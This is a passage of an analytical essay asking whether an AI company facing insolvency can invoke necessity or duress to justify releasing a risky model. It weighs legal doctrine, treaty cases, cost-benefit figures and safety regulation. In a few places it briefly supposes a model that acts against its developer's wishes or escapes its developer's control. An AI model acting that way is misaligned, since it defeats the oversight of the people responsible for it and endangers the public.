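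English judges are stricter about duress. Aytach Hasan had worked as a driver and minder for a woman who ran an escort agency, and her boyfriend, Frank Sullivan, had a reputation as a violent drug dealer. Hasan said that Sullivan ambushed him and threatened to harm him and his family unless he burgled a house. Hasan broke in, carrying a knife. According to the House of Lords' *R v Hasan (Aytach)* (2005), the trial judge told the jury to reject duress if Hasan had voluntarily put himself in a position where he knew he was likely to face threats, and the jury convicted him.

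The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction, but the Lords restored it and went further than the trial judge. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's summary of the ruling, also cited as *R v Z*, people who associate with criminals lose the defence if they foresaw, or ought reasonably to have foreseen, the risk of being compelled by threats of violence. They need not have foreseen that anyone would make them commit a crime. Baroness Hale disagreed on that point. She wrote that a woman who stays with a violent man may know that he will force her to cook and clean, but that she should not lose the defence for that reason if he forces her to shoplift.

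Section 35 of the German Criminal Code gives courts more discretion. A person who could be expected to accept the danger loses the excuse, and having caused the danger is one reason to expect this. The court may still reduce the penalty, except for people such as soldiers and firefighters, whose jobs require them to accept danger.

| Rule | Someone who knew the risk and took it anyway | Someone who should have known |
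|---|---|---|
| Model Penal Code, duress | Loses the defence to every offence | Loses it if negligence is enough for the offence |
| Model Penal Code, necessity | Loses it if recklessness is enough for the offence | Loses it if negligence is enough for the offence |
| New York Penal Law, duress | Loses it | Keeps it |
| English duress, after joining criminals | Loses it | Loses it |
| German Code, section 35 | Loses it if expected to accept the danger, but may get a lower penalty | The same |

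Most of these rules would not cover a shortage of money, but they suggest what to ask about a firm that pleads one. The English rule is the least suitable model, because the Lords adopted it to discourage people from associating with known criminals, and there is no similar reason to discourage companies from associating with investors. Hale's objection is more useful, because a firm may have expected its investors to bargain hard without expecting to end up endangering the public.

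### Blaming the earlier choice

*Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense* (Robinson, 1985) argues that rules like these use the wrong test. In one of its examples, a defective muffler on a camper van starts a forest fire, and the driver burns a field as a firebreak to limit the damage. Some American states would have denied the driver a defence because he caused the emergency, even if he was blameless. Others would have denied it only if he was at fault, but Robinson asks whether that fault must concern the muffler, the spark, the forest fire, the danger to a town, or the eventual need to burn the field.

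We can ask the same question about an AI firm. It might have been careless about its borrowing, about how long its cash would last, or about the chance that it would release a dangerous model to stay in business. Only the last closely concerns the public.

When people create the circumstances that give them a defence, Robinson would let them keep it for the later act but punish them for creating those circumstances, according to what they intended or foresaw about that act. Suppose a man starts a forest fire so that he will be entitled to burn his enemy's farm as a firebreak. Once the fire threatens a town, everyone should want the farm burned. Taking away the man's defence would give him less reason to burn it and would let the farmer lawfully stop him. Robinson would instead convict him of intentionally destroying the farm, because he intended to destroy it when he started the fire. If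 he had only been aware of a risk that someone would have to burn the farm, he would be guilty of recklessly destroying it.

This reasoning works better for justifications than for excuses, because we want the schemer to burn the farm but do not want the firm to release its model. Robinson would preserve excuses for a different reason, that people who cannot control what they do still cannot control it if they caused their own condition. A man who asks a hypnotist to make him kill his wife is to blame for going to the hypnotist, not for what he does in a trance. This is persuasive about hypnosis, but less so about a company whose directors can still read the safety report and vote. The directors may be to blame both for getting the company into trouble and for how they got it out.

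Alexander (2013) argues in *Causing the Conditions of One's Defense* that we need no special doctrine for people who create the conditions of their own defense. We should judge what they did at each time separately. In his example, Frank wants to kill Frida but fears a conviction. He knows that the Mob also wants her dead, so he goes to its headquarters hoping someone will threaten to kill him unless he kills her. Someone makes the threat, and Frank kills her. Alexander would excuse the killing viewed on its own, but he holds Frank guilty of purposeful homicide for what he set in motion by going to the Mob.

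Alexander also thinks the outcome makes no difference to blame. A driver with epilepsy who knowingly skips his medicine does wrong when he sets off, whether or not he has a seizure. Similarly, a firm imposes a risk on the public when it signs contracts knowing that a bad year would push it into dangerous releases. Signing them is wrong even if the bad year never comes.

*Exculpation as Inculpation* (Christopher 2017) observes that criminal law mostly denies a defence to defendants who contrived the conditions for it, while most theorists would allow the defence and punish the contriving. A firm would gain little from the theorists' approach. It could be excused for the release and still be to blame for the danger, because of the contracts that created the pressure.

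### Could the firm have seen it coming?

Moral philosophers call a similar idea tracing. A man may be too drunk to control his car, but we blame him for the crash because we trace it to his free choice to drink. Tracing seems to require that he could have foreseen that sort of outcome.

In *The Trouble with Tracing*, Vargas (2005) objects that people often could not have foreseen what their earlier choices would lead to. In his best-known case, a middle-aged manager named Jeff is rude and insensitive when he lays off employees. He is like this because he set out as a teenager to become more of a jerk. Jeff seems blameworthy for his rudeness, but at fifteen he could not have foreseen the layoffs. Vargas concludes that we must give up tracing blame back to earlier choices, rethink what people need to know to be responsible, or accept that people are responsible less often than we suppose.

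Fischer and Tognazzini (2009), in *The Truth About Tracing*, reply that Jeff did not have to foresee the particular layoffs. He could have foreseen that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat people badly. Shabo (2014), in *More Trouble with Tracing*, accepts that this reply may answer Vargas's cases, but thinks tracing has other problems.

How we describe the result matters as much for a company. People who signed a computing contract in 2026 could know that a company short of cash is tempted to test less and release sooner, even if they could not know which model the company might rush out in 2029 or what would go wrong with it. If this general knowledge is enough, Vargas's objection gives an AI firm little help. The objection would help more if the pressure came from something the firm's directors had no reason to expect, such as a war that destroyed data centres they had already paid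 for.

### Argentina's plea of necessity

The closest precedent for a plea of financial necessity comes from a country, Argentina. During the 1990s it fixed the peso at one US dollar and sold off its gas industry. To attract foreign investors, it let gas companies calculate their tariffs in dollars and raise them in line with American inflation. In late 2001 depositors rushed to withdraw their savings, the government restricted withdrawals and then defaulted on its debts, and people died in riots. An emergency law in January 2002 ended the fixed exchange rate and converted the tariffs into pesos at the old rate. The tariffs soon lost most of their dollar value. American investors claimed compensation under a treaty between Argentina and the United States, and Argentina pleaded necessity.

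Article 25 of the Articles on State Responsibility, which the United Nations' International Law Commission adopted in 2001, sets out the general rule on when a state may plead necessity. Breaking its obligation must have been the only way to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril", and the breach must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which it owed the obligation, or of the international community. The plea also fails if the obligation itself excludes it or if the state "has contributed to the situation of necessity". The Commission's commentary adds that a contribution bars the plea only if it is substantial, not incidental. Without that qualification, hardly any government could plead necessity in an economic crisis, since its own policies always have some effect on the economy.

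A successful plea under Article 25 means the state's act was not wrongful, so the plea is closer to a justification than to an excuse. But justifications and excuses both raise the question of whether a party that contributed to the situation can still rely on them.

In *CMS v Argentina* (2005), the tribunal rejected Argentina's plea of necessity and awarded about $133 million to CMS, which owned nearly 30% of a gas transport company. The tribunal accepted that Argentina's economic crisis was severe, but did not think it amounted to total collapse or that the government's response was the only one available. It also found that government policies going back to the 1980s had contributed substantially to the crisis, although events abroad had made it worse.

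In *LG&E v Argentina* (2006), another tribunal considered the same emergency law under the same treaty and accepted the plea for the period from 1 December 2001 to 26 April 2003. LG&E, which owned shares in three gas distributors, could claim only for losses outside those dates. The tribunal thought the crisis had threatened the collapse of the state. It said LG&E had not proved that Argentina contributed to the crisis. It also said the government had tried to make the crisis less severe.

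The tribunals disagreed partly about the treaty's own emergency clause, which allows measures necessary for public order or essential security and does not mention contribution. The LG&E tribunal relied mainly on this clause and used Article 25 as support, while the CMS tribunal read the conditions of Article 25 into the clause. A committee that reviewed the CMS award in 2007 called this an error of law, but it had limited powers and let Argentina's liability stand. The tribunals also differed over the facts and who had to prove them. The CMS tribunal was satisfied that decades of policy had helped to cause the crisis, whereas the LG&E tribunal expected the investor to prove it.

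An AI firm should have to prove that it was not substantially at fault for the financial pressure, because it has the forecasts and board minutes and the public does not. It should also have to say when its emergency began and when it would end. The LG&E tribunal set such dates for Argentina, but a firm that has needed more capital every year since its founding would find it hard to do the same.

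Argentina had a stronger case for necessity than any company would. It was trying to protect tens of millions of people, and its measures cost investors money rather than endangering strangers' lives. Even so, one tribunal counted Argentina's own policies against it because they had contributed to the crisis.

### Founding, buying and promising

Several choices can later put an AI firm under pressure, beginning with its founders' decision to start a company that must stay at the frontier. In 2015, OpenAI's founders thought progress would depend more on ideas than on supercomputers, so they could hardly have foreseen the company's bills in 2026. Anthropic's founders knew more when they started their company in 2021, because they had worked at OpenAI while it was learning how much money it needed.

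Even so, founding a company is only a remote cause of releasing a dangerous model, and most founders presumably expect to resist the temptation. The CMS tribunal also looked far into the past, but it blamed Argentina's policies rather than the country's existence. The founding matters more when a firm says it *must* be at the frontier. If that need comes from the firm's own business plan, outsiders did not impose it.

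Long compute contracts are much more closely connected to the pressure, and Anthropic understood the danger. In the February 2026 interview in which he spoke of the "pressure to survive economically", Amodei also explained why Anthropic was not buying more compute. A data centre takes one or two years to build and reserve, so the company has to guess its revenue that far ahead. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) reports his arithmetic. Starting from about $10 billion a year, two more years of tenfold growth would bring revenue to $1 trillion. If Anthropic bought $1 trillion of compute on that assumption and took in even $800 billion, Amodei said, "there's no hedge on Earth" that could save it from bankruptcy. If revenue grew fivefold each year instead, it would reach only $250 billion.

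Anthropic therefore bought less than it could have and accepted that it might not be able to serve every customer. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of "YOLOing", or spending without fully understanding the risks.

His remarks are good evidence that Anthropic was not reckless about its finances at the time, since it saw the danger and limited its purchases. The computing shortage it ran into a few months later suggests that the caution was real. But Anthropic can no longer say that it did not foresee the danger. When it signed further contracts in 2026, it knew that being wrong by a single year could be fatal. By October it had committed to spending hundreds of billions of dollars. Kahn reports that it has tried to reduce the risk by persuading business customers to accept multi-year contracts with fixed minimum payments. In June, however, it was still due only about $10.8 billion in revenue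 under its existing contracts, roughly 2% of what it had promised to cloud providers.

Financial caution does not show that Anthropic was careful about risks to the public. Amodei was explaining how to avoid bankruptcy, not what Anthropic would do if bankruptcy came close, which matters more on Robinson's approach. Anthropic could point to its record of safety work, but Amodei's remark about keeping its values under pressure suggests he knew that a shortage of money would push the company to compromise them.

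Firms can also create or reduce pressure through what they tell investors. Anthropic told buyers of its shares to expect slower growth, which makes a slow year easier to defend. OpenAI reportedly agreed that its 2024 investors could reclaim their money if it did not restructure by a deadline. If a firm gave investors the same right should its next model be late, it would have a very poor excuse for releasing the model too early, because it had agreed to the penalty.

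### What if the commitments were reasonable?

The firm's best reply is that it did nothing wrong when it made its commitments. Causing your own predicament does not always count against you. Suppose a country doctor drives out in a snowstorm to see a patient, gets stuck, and breaks into a cabin to keep warm. She put herself in danger just as much as someone who went out for fun, but few people would hold it against her because she had a good reason. Alexander's account also supports her, since he thinks culpability depends on the risks to others that people believe they are creating and their reasons for creating them.

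An AI firm could say that it also had a good reason. It might believe that the world is safer with a careful company at the frontier, and that no company can be there without buying huge amounts of compute. If that is true, it may justify signing the compute contracts. But the firm has to weigh the risk that the contracts will make it less careful. If it signed them because the world needed a careful company, it cannot then use them to excuse being careless.

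The firm might say instead that its forecasts were sensible and it was unlucky. Many good businesses fail this way, and it would be unfair to call every failed forecast a fault. Agule (2016) goes further and rejects tracing altogether, because it blames people he calls unlucky Odysseus agents. Odysseus had himself tied to the mast before he heard the Sirens. If someone takes similar precautions and they fail, Agule thinks we should not hold that person responsible for what they do while incapacitated.

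This helps only a firm that tied itself to something. A bet that pays off nine times in ten may be sensible for shareholders, who lose their money the tenth time. But if the firm would respond to losing by skipping safety tests, the bet also puts the public at risk without its consent. We therefore need to know what the firm planned to do if its revenue fell short. If it had planned to cut spending on future models, or close if necessary, it took the risk mainly on itself. If it had no plan, or expected to hurry its next release, the commitments were unreasonable towards the public even if every investor approved of them.

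Managers may also inherit the pressure. A chief executive who joins after the company has signed its contracts is not to blame for them, and might have a better excuse than her predecessor. The company's excuse is no better than before, because it signed the contracts. Her excuse weakens each time she renews a contract or signs a new one, because by then she knows the pressure the old ones created.

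## Can a firm's insolvency be weighed against a catastrophic risk?

A firm that runs short of money through bad luck did not create the financial pressure it faces, but releasing a dangerous model may still do far more harm than the firm would have suffered by closing. Proportionality requires that the harm people do bear some reasonable relation to the harm they avoid. Justifications and excuses apply this requirement differently.

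Someone who claims to have done the right thing must show that they avoided more harm than they caused. They may still be excused if they caused more, as long as it was not out of all proportion to the harm they avoided. Janice may have an excuse even though her theft from the hospital did more harm than it prevented, but someone who blows up a city to avoid a broken finger has none. In *Latimer*, the Supreme Court of Canada required the harm avoided to be at least comparable to the harm done.

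An AI firm usually creates only a chance of harm. The common way to account for this is to multiply the size of the harm by its probability, so that a one-in-ten chance of killing ten people counts as one expected death. To compare expected deaths with the firm's insolvency, we need to know what would be lost if the firm failed.

### What does insolvency destroy?

When a company cannot pay its debts, its property usually passes to new owners. A recent example is Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters. Earlier in 2026 it settled several lawsuits accusing it of pushing teenagers towards self-harm and suicide (Harrison Dupré, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, 2026). On 12 October it filed for bankruptcy under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its affairs (Character.AI, *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*,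 2026). AiSeek's *Character.AI Enters Bankruptcy Sale Process, Proposes to Sell Some Assets to Disney* (2026) puts its assets and liabilities at $50 million to $100 million each.

Character.AI announced the results of an auction on 2 December. A new company called Smirks and Pangs, backed by the investment firm Octave Advisors, won the brand, the apps and the AI models. It bid more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney bid $20 million for a permanent licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. The court still has to approve both sales. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company says the service will continue and adult users will keep their characters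 and chat histories. Accounts of users under 18 will not transfer.

The shareholders will probably lose the most, because a bankrupt company must pay its creditors first and the two bids add up to little more than the lowest estimate of its debts. Employees may lose their jobs if the buyer doesn't want them. Most customers should notice little difference, and the technology will survive.

The loudest objections to the sale concerned the user data that would remain. Harrison Dupré reports that attorneys general from 42 states tried to block the sale because they feared for children's privacy. They said the company held chats from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. Character.AI replied that the buyer wanted to run the platform, not to trade in data.

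The failure of a leading AI firm would do more damage. Its computing suppliers might have built data centres for a customer that could no longer pay. Research teams would break up, and businesses with products built on the firm's models would have to switch to other models. But other firms could rent the data centres and hire the researchers. If customers moved to a rival, the rival's shareholders would gain some of what the failed firm's shareholders lost.

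A firm might argue that if it became insolvent, a careless buyer could acquire its models. That could be a serious danger, and a court might not prevent the sale. But this argument would be a justification rather than an excuse, and the firm would have to show that the danger from a buyer was greater than the danger from its own release.

### Comparing money with lives

Government agencies often have to compare money with lives, for example when they decide whether a safer road is worth building. American agencies use the value of a statistical life, which they estimate from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently sets this value at $14.2 million for analyses in 2025 prices.

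Suppose, in the firm's favour, that a company worth $1.5 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value when it listed, will certainly lose all of that value unless it releases a model now, and that nobody else will gain any of it.

$1.5 trillion ÷ $14.2 million ≈ 106,000 lives

The company's loss is as great a harm as an added risk of about 10.6% of an accident that would kill a million people, or about 1 in 76,000 of one that would kill all eight billion people alive. If the firm added more risk than that in either case, it could not claim that it had avoided the greater harm.

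An excuse would allow the harm caused to be greater than the harm avoided, but no court has said how many times greater. If the limit were ten times, the firm could be excused for imposing a 1 in 7,600 chance of killing everyone. It could also be excused for killing a million people with certainty, because ten times 106,000 is more than a million. Nobody would accept that, so either the limit must be much lower or an excuse cannot depend on this calculation alone.

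The assumptions are also too generous to the firm in one respect and perhaps too harsh in two others:

- **Transfers.** Suppose nine-tenths of the company's value would pass to rivals, creditors and new owners. The true loss is then $150 billion, or about 10,600 lives.
- **Added risk.** Suppose rivals would impose four-fifths of the same risk anyway. The firm is then responsible for adding only the remaining fifth.
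- **Benefits.** Suppose that having the model sooner would save 50,000 lives, perhaps by speeding up medical research.

The table gives the total risk at which the release would break even, including any risk that rivals would impose anyway.

| Assumptions | Chance of killing one million | Chance of killing eight billion |
|---|---|---|
| The whole $1.5 trillion is lost | 10.6% | 1 in 76,000 |
| Nine-tenths of it is a transfer | 1.1% | 1 in 760,000 |
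| The firm adds a fifth of the risk | 53% | 1 in 15,000 |
| The release saves 50,000 lives | 16% | 1 in 51,000 |
| All three changes | 30% | 1 in 26,000 |
| All three, but rivals would also bring four-fifths of the benefits | 10.3% | 1 in 78,000 |

A firm that says its rivals would release a similar model anyway has to discount the benefits of its own model as well as the risks. In the last row, the firm gets credit for saving only 10,000 lives, and the result happens to be close to the original one.

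The firm should discount its own loss for probability too. If waiting a year would raise its chance of failure by 25 percentage points, it should count only a quarter of the loss. Firms that plead financial pressure tend to describe their own ruin as certain and a catastrophe for the public as unlikely.

The result depends most on the assumed chance of catastrophe. The changes in the table move the break-even point by a factor of about 50 at most, but estimates of the danger differ by far more. At the lower end of Amodei's estimate, AI has a 10% chance of destroying humanity. If one release accounted for a thousandth of that, it would carry a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone, or 800,000 expected deaths. That is more than seven times the 106,000 lives that equal the company's whole value. Someone who put the release's chance of killing everyone at one in a billion would expect only eight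 deaths, and the company's value would easily outweigh them.

Nobody can measure this chance well. Even for chemical plants and similar sites, Britain's Health and Safety Executive warns in *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* that estimates of how often an accident will happen may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Engineers can base those estimates on records of past explosions, but an AI firm has no such records for catastrophes.

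### Would people accept the risk?

Even a reliable calculation would not show that the firm may endanger people who never agreed to it. At the American figure, a 1 in 76,000 chance of death is worth about $188 to each person, or $1.5 trillion for eight billion people. The calculation therefore treats everyone on Earth as if they had accepted the risk for $188, but the firm pays them nothing. Paying them all would use up the firm's entire value. Even people who would accept the risk for $188 have not given the firm permission to impose it, just as a homeowner who would sell her front window for $200 has not given her neighbour permission to break it.

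The value of a statistical life also reflects what people would pay for small reductions in risk, and was never meant to be the price of a person. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) explains that valuing a prevented death at £1 million means only that a risk reduction of 1 in 100,000 is worth about £10 to an average person. Someone who would pay £10 for that reduction might refuse any sum in return for certain death. The calculation also leaves out the future generations who would never exist if everyone died.

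Using a lower figure for poorer countries, where people can afford to pay less for safety, would make it easier to justify endangering people because they are poor. The calculation therefore uses an American figure for the whole world, though this may seem to exaggerate the harm.

The firm could fairly reply that we impose risks on each other without consent all the time. If every pedestrian had a veto, nobody could drive. But drivers mostly accept the same kind of danger from others that they create, nearly everyone benefits from roads, and legislators set the speed limits. The public benefits from AI as well, so the firm might be able to defend its release in a similar way. It would have to rely on those benefits, though, because its solvency does little for most of the people it endangers. It would also need a fair way to decide how much danger is acceptable, which a vote of its own board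 would not provide.

### Safety rules that close firms

Legislators and judges have had to decide how far a company's financial survival should limit other people's safety. The US Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires the Secretary of Labor to protect workers from toxic materials "to the extent feasible". In *Industrial Union Department v. Hodgson* (1974), unions challenged the Secretary for giving employers four years to meet a stricter limit on asbestos dust. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted that the Secretary could consider cost, because Congress had not meant to make it generally impossible for employers to stay in business. But it said a standard could be feasible even if it reduced profits or caused the "economic demise" of an employer that had lagged behind its industry in protecting workers.

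The court was more concerned about harm to a whole industry. It said the Secretary could delay a standard that only a few leading firms could meet quickly, or one that would leave an industry unable to compete with imports. It still sent the four-year delay back for reconsideration, because the Secretary had not explained why industries that could comply sooner should be given so long.

The Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, took the same approach in *American Federation of Labor & Congress of Industrial Organizations v. Brennan* (1975). The Secretary of Labor had dropped a rule requiring factories to set up their metal presses so that workers need not put their hands inside, partly because the rule would close many small workshops. The court thought that Congress had expected safety standards to close some marginal firms, but that the Secretary could take account of "massive economic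 dislocation", partly because firms facing ruin would probably evade the rule. The court still told the Secretary to explain the decision better, because many factories could have afforded to comply.

The US Supreme Court went further in *American Textile Mfrs. Inst. v. Donovan* (1981). According to the opinion, the government had estimated that its cotton dust standard would cost the industry $656.5 million, and employers argued that the government had to show a reasonable relationship between the standard's costs and benefits. OSHRC's *Sun Ship, Inc* (1982) summarises the ruling as holding that "feasible" just means achievable, and that Congress intended workers' health to outweigh everything except what would make protecting it unachievable. The government therefore did not have to do a calculation like the one above.

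These decisions would be little help to an AI firm whose rivals could afford the precaution it wanted to skip. If a safety rule would bankrupt every leading AI firm, a regulator following the same approach could soften or delay it. But the regulator would make that decision, after hearing from the people at risk as well as the companies.

In *Hodgson* the experts disagreed sharply about how dangerous the lower levels of asbestos dust were, and the court let the Secretary resolve the doubt in favour of the workers. The ruling weakens a firm's possible objection that asbestos had already killed thousands of people, whereas an AI catastrophe has never happened. Unlike those workers, the people an AI firm endangers receive no wages from it and cannot escape the risk by looking for another job, so they seem to have an even better claim to protection.

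### Can a British firm say it cannot afford to be safe?

British safety law allows the burden of a precaution to be weighed against the risk, but the test is designed to favour the people at risk. It comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a claim over the death of a miner when an underground road gave way. The mine's owner had a duty to make the road secure unless it could prove that this was not "reasonably practicable", as CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017) explains. Lord Justice Asquith said that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner escapes liability only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the risk and that burden, with the risk insignificant by comparison. Bampton (2025), in *ALARP*, adds that the owner must make this comparison before the accident.

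The test requires a British employer to take a precaution even if it costs rather more than the harm it prevents. An excuse is more lenient, because it can excuse someone who does more harm than they avoid. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two easy cases. Spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not.

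For harder cases, HSE has no fixed formula. When a risk borders on unacceptable, its inspectors of major hazards start from the position that a company should spend at least ten times what the safety benefit is worth. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft of HSE's guidance, gives the example of a chemical plant with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 240. Preventing the explosion is worth £8,200 over 25 years, but the company might have to spend up to about £82,000 on it. The checklist adds that no calculation of costs and benefits can justify an intolerable risk.

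HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* says that a company's ability to afford a precaution "is not a legitimate factor" in assessing its cost, so that all companies face the same rules. The same ventilation system might be a trivial expense for one factory and ruin another, but both must install it unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Otherwise a badly financed company could undercut its competitors by spending less on safety.

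On this approach, an AI firm could count the cost of a delay, but not the fact that the cost would bankrupt it. It also could not count all its delayed income as a loss. The checklist treats oil left in the ground during safety work as deferred production, so the operator can count little more than the interest it loses by selling later. An AI firm whose customers would buy the model a year later is in a similar position, although customers who left for a rival might be a real loss.

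If a year's delay cost $50 billion, applying HSE's factor of ten to the American value of a life would require the firm to wait whenever the delay prevented at least about 350 expected deaths. That is equivalent to reducing the chance of killing everyone by about 1 in 23 million.

SHP's *Legislation and proportionality* criticises the British test, noting that the 1949 case was a personal injury claim, not a prosecution, and came before the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. HSE acknowledges that courts have given no authoritative guidance on which factors make a cost grossly disproportionate. In 2025 it was reviewing its guidelines for inspectors but did not intend to change the principles of its framework for deciding which risks are tolerable. None of this would justify giving other people less protection because a firm is short of money.

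### Paying for the dock

Even if the firm were right to release its model, it might still owe something to the people it harmed. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a steamship had finished unloading at a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, when a storm made it too dangerous to leave. The crew kept the ship tied to the dock and replaced the ropes as they wore out. The wind and waves threw the ship against the dock and did $500 of damage.

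The Minnesota Supreme Court agreed that the captain had acted prudently, but it made the ship's owner pay for the damage to the dock because the crew had deliberately saved the ship by letting the dock be damaged. The court compared the owner to a starving man who may take the food he needs but ought to pay for it when he can. Two judges dissented because they thought the ship was lawfully at the dock and that people who go into business with shipowners accept the risk of storms. That argument would not help an AI firm against members of the public who had never done business with it.

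If the same principle applied to AI, a firm with a complete justification for its release would still have to compensate its victims. The shipowner could pay $500 and keep a valuable ship. But a firm that releases a model because it is nearly out of money probably could not pay for even a fairly small accident, and insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophic one. In either case, the victims would bear much of the cost of keeping the firm in business.

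## What else could a firm under pressure do?

An AI firm that says it had no real choice has to show that its other options were not good enough. The US Supreme Court stated the legal rule in *United States v. Bailey* (1980), which concerned four men who escaped from the District of Columbia jail and were caught between one month and three and a half months later. Two of them testified that guards had beaten prisoners and threatened to kill them. The trial judge refused to let the jury consider duress or necessity, and the Supreme Court agreed.

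Justice Rehnquist wrote for the majority that both defences fail if the defendant had a reasonable, legal alternative, meaning a chance to avoid the threatened harm without committing the crime.

An alternative can be reasonable even if it is costly or dangerous. Rehnquist cited a case in which someone had threatened to kill a man's relatives. The man lost the defence because he could have contacted the police, even though they might not have been able to save his family. The U.S. Department of Justice's *1816. Defenses -- Duress*, a guide for prosecutors, applies the same rule to prisoners who face an immediate threat of death. So a firm cannot reject an option merely because the firm would lose money, customers or its independence.

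The rule helps the firm in one respect, because an alternative counts only if it avoids the threatened harm. Closing down is therefore not an alternative for a firm that fears closure. But the firm still has to argue that nobody could fairly expect it to accept the loss, which is much harder when avoiding the loss means endangering the public.

The escapees lost because they had not made a genuine effort to surrender once they were out of danger. Escape is an offence that continues as long as the prisoner is at large, so they needed a defence for staying away as well as for leaving. One of them said he had called the FBI three times, but the Court gave no weight to "vague and necessarily self-serving statements" about good intentions. The two dissenting justices would have given surrender less importance. A firm that keeps a dangerous model running would likewise have to reconsider its alternatives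 whenever its position improved, for example after raising more money.

### Delaying, restricting or selling something safer

Anthropic restricted one model and delayed another in 2026. In April it gave Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at hacking, only to selected organisations so they could secure their software. In June it released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. A restricted release gives defenders a head start, but it does not protect anyone if someone steals the model or the developer loses control of it.

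In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reprints Amodei's reply to a critic, which lists the Mythos delay among choices that were "very costly to us commercially". The company kept growing quickly, so it could evidently bear the cost.

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would delay its next model by at least six weeks. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei might extend the delay in January if he was not satisfied with progress on safety and security. Johnson describes a delay to the release, while ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) describes a delay to training, which would presumably postpone the release too.

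Anthropic's shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). *AI* (Parekh, 2026), citing Reuters, puts the rise at about 8% in early trading. This is evidence against the assumption that investors punish any sign of caution. But investors may have liked something else in the announcement, and six weeks is a short time, so the rise does not show that a year's delay would cost the firm little.

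A firm can also sell less risky products. It could keep selling its existing models, whose dangers it has had time to study, and postpone new ones. Doing so would take much less computing, though customers might leave for a rival with a better model.

The firm could instead block the most dangerous uses of a new model. Amodei says Anthropic has very strong safeguards against biological weapons and has stopped possible attempts to misuse its models. Such safeguards probably also turn away some legitimate researchers. They make misuse less likely but do little about a model that acts against its developer's wishes.

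### Raising patient money

A firm could also find investors who will tolerate delay. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence with two others in 2024. They planned to release no product until they had built a safe superintelligence, and said their business model insulated the work from short-term commercial pressure. Investors gave them $1 billion within a few months.

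That is far less than the $130 billion that OpenAI held in December 2026, so a firm that relies on patient investors may have to work with much less compute. The effect on risk is also uncertain. A company without customers has less reason to rush out a product, but outsiders learn less about its systems, and its first release could be extremely powerful. This company's investors could still lose patience, but its founders showed that a firm can get such terms, at least when it has famous researchers and has not yet promised investors fast growth.

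### Selling, helping a rival or closing

DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, sold itself to Google in 2014. The sale gave it a rich owner, and its founders reportedly got Google to promise not to use its technology for military purposes. But a seller cannot count on the buyer to keep its commitments. In 2025 Google dropped its own public pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

Inflection, which developed the chatbot Pi, made a partial exit in 2024. Microsoft hired two of Inflection's three founders and most of its staff, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly to license its models. Inflection survived as a smaller business.

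Selling the company solves its financial problem without a dangerous release, so it is a serious alternative under the *Bailey* rule. The founders lose control and may get a poor price. The sale may not make the public safer, because the buyer might release the same model a month later. A company worth over a trillion dollars would also struggle to find a buyer, and competition regulators might block a sale to one of the few companies that could afford it.

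A firm could instead stop competing and help a safer rival, as OpenAI promised to do in its 2018 Charter. This might happen, for example, if the rival had a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years. OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is safe enough or close enough to count. By helping, it would lose its lead and much of its revenue, but the race would have one fewer company. Whatever the clause's formal status now, OpenAI has shown no sign of acting on it, and it competed fiercely with Anthropic throughout 2026.

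Finally, a firm could wind down. Staff would lose their jobs and shareholders much of their money, but the firm would add no further risk if it kept its models out of careless hands. This is easiest to arrange while the firm is still solvent, when it could delete its most dangerous model or sell only its safer ones. A firm that waits for bankruptcy has much less control over who gets its models.

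### What if careless firms set the pace?

The main objection is that any of these steps could make the world more dangerous. If a careful firm stops, its rivals may carry on, hire its researchers and take its customers. The firms with the weakest safeguards would then build the most powerful systems, and the careful firm could no longer study those systems or influence how governments regulate them.

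Anthropic used this argument in February 2026 when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. In earlier versions, it had committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. Version 3.0 dropped that unconditional commitment. Anthropic (2026) said that tests often could not settle whether a model was dangerous enough to need stricter safeguards, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. For example, researchers at RAND had judged that the security needed to stop the most capable states from stealing a model was "currently not possible".

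The announcement also contains evidence against any plea of hardship. Anthropic said it had introduced its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company", and its worry was about later safeguards for more capable models. Even if no company can build those later safeguards alone, any company can decline to build a model that would require them.

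Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose latest version, 3.4, took effect in July, describes the danger of one developer pausing while others go ahead without strong protections. It says this situation "has not yet arisen" but "looks likely enough that we want to prepare for it". Preparing may be sensible, but a firm can hardly plead that it was under pressure from something that had not happened.

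Anthropic replaced the unconditional commitment with three that depend on its competitors. The first two apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its whole research staff or double the pace of AI progress.

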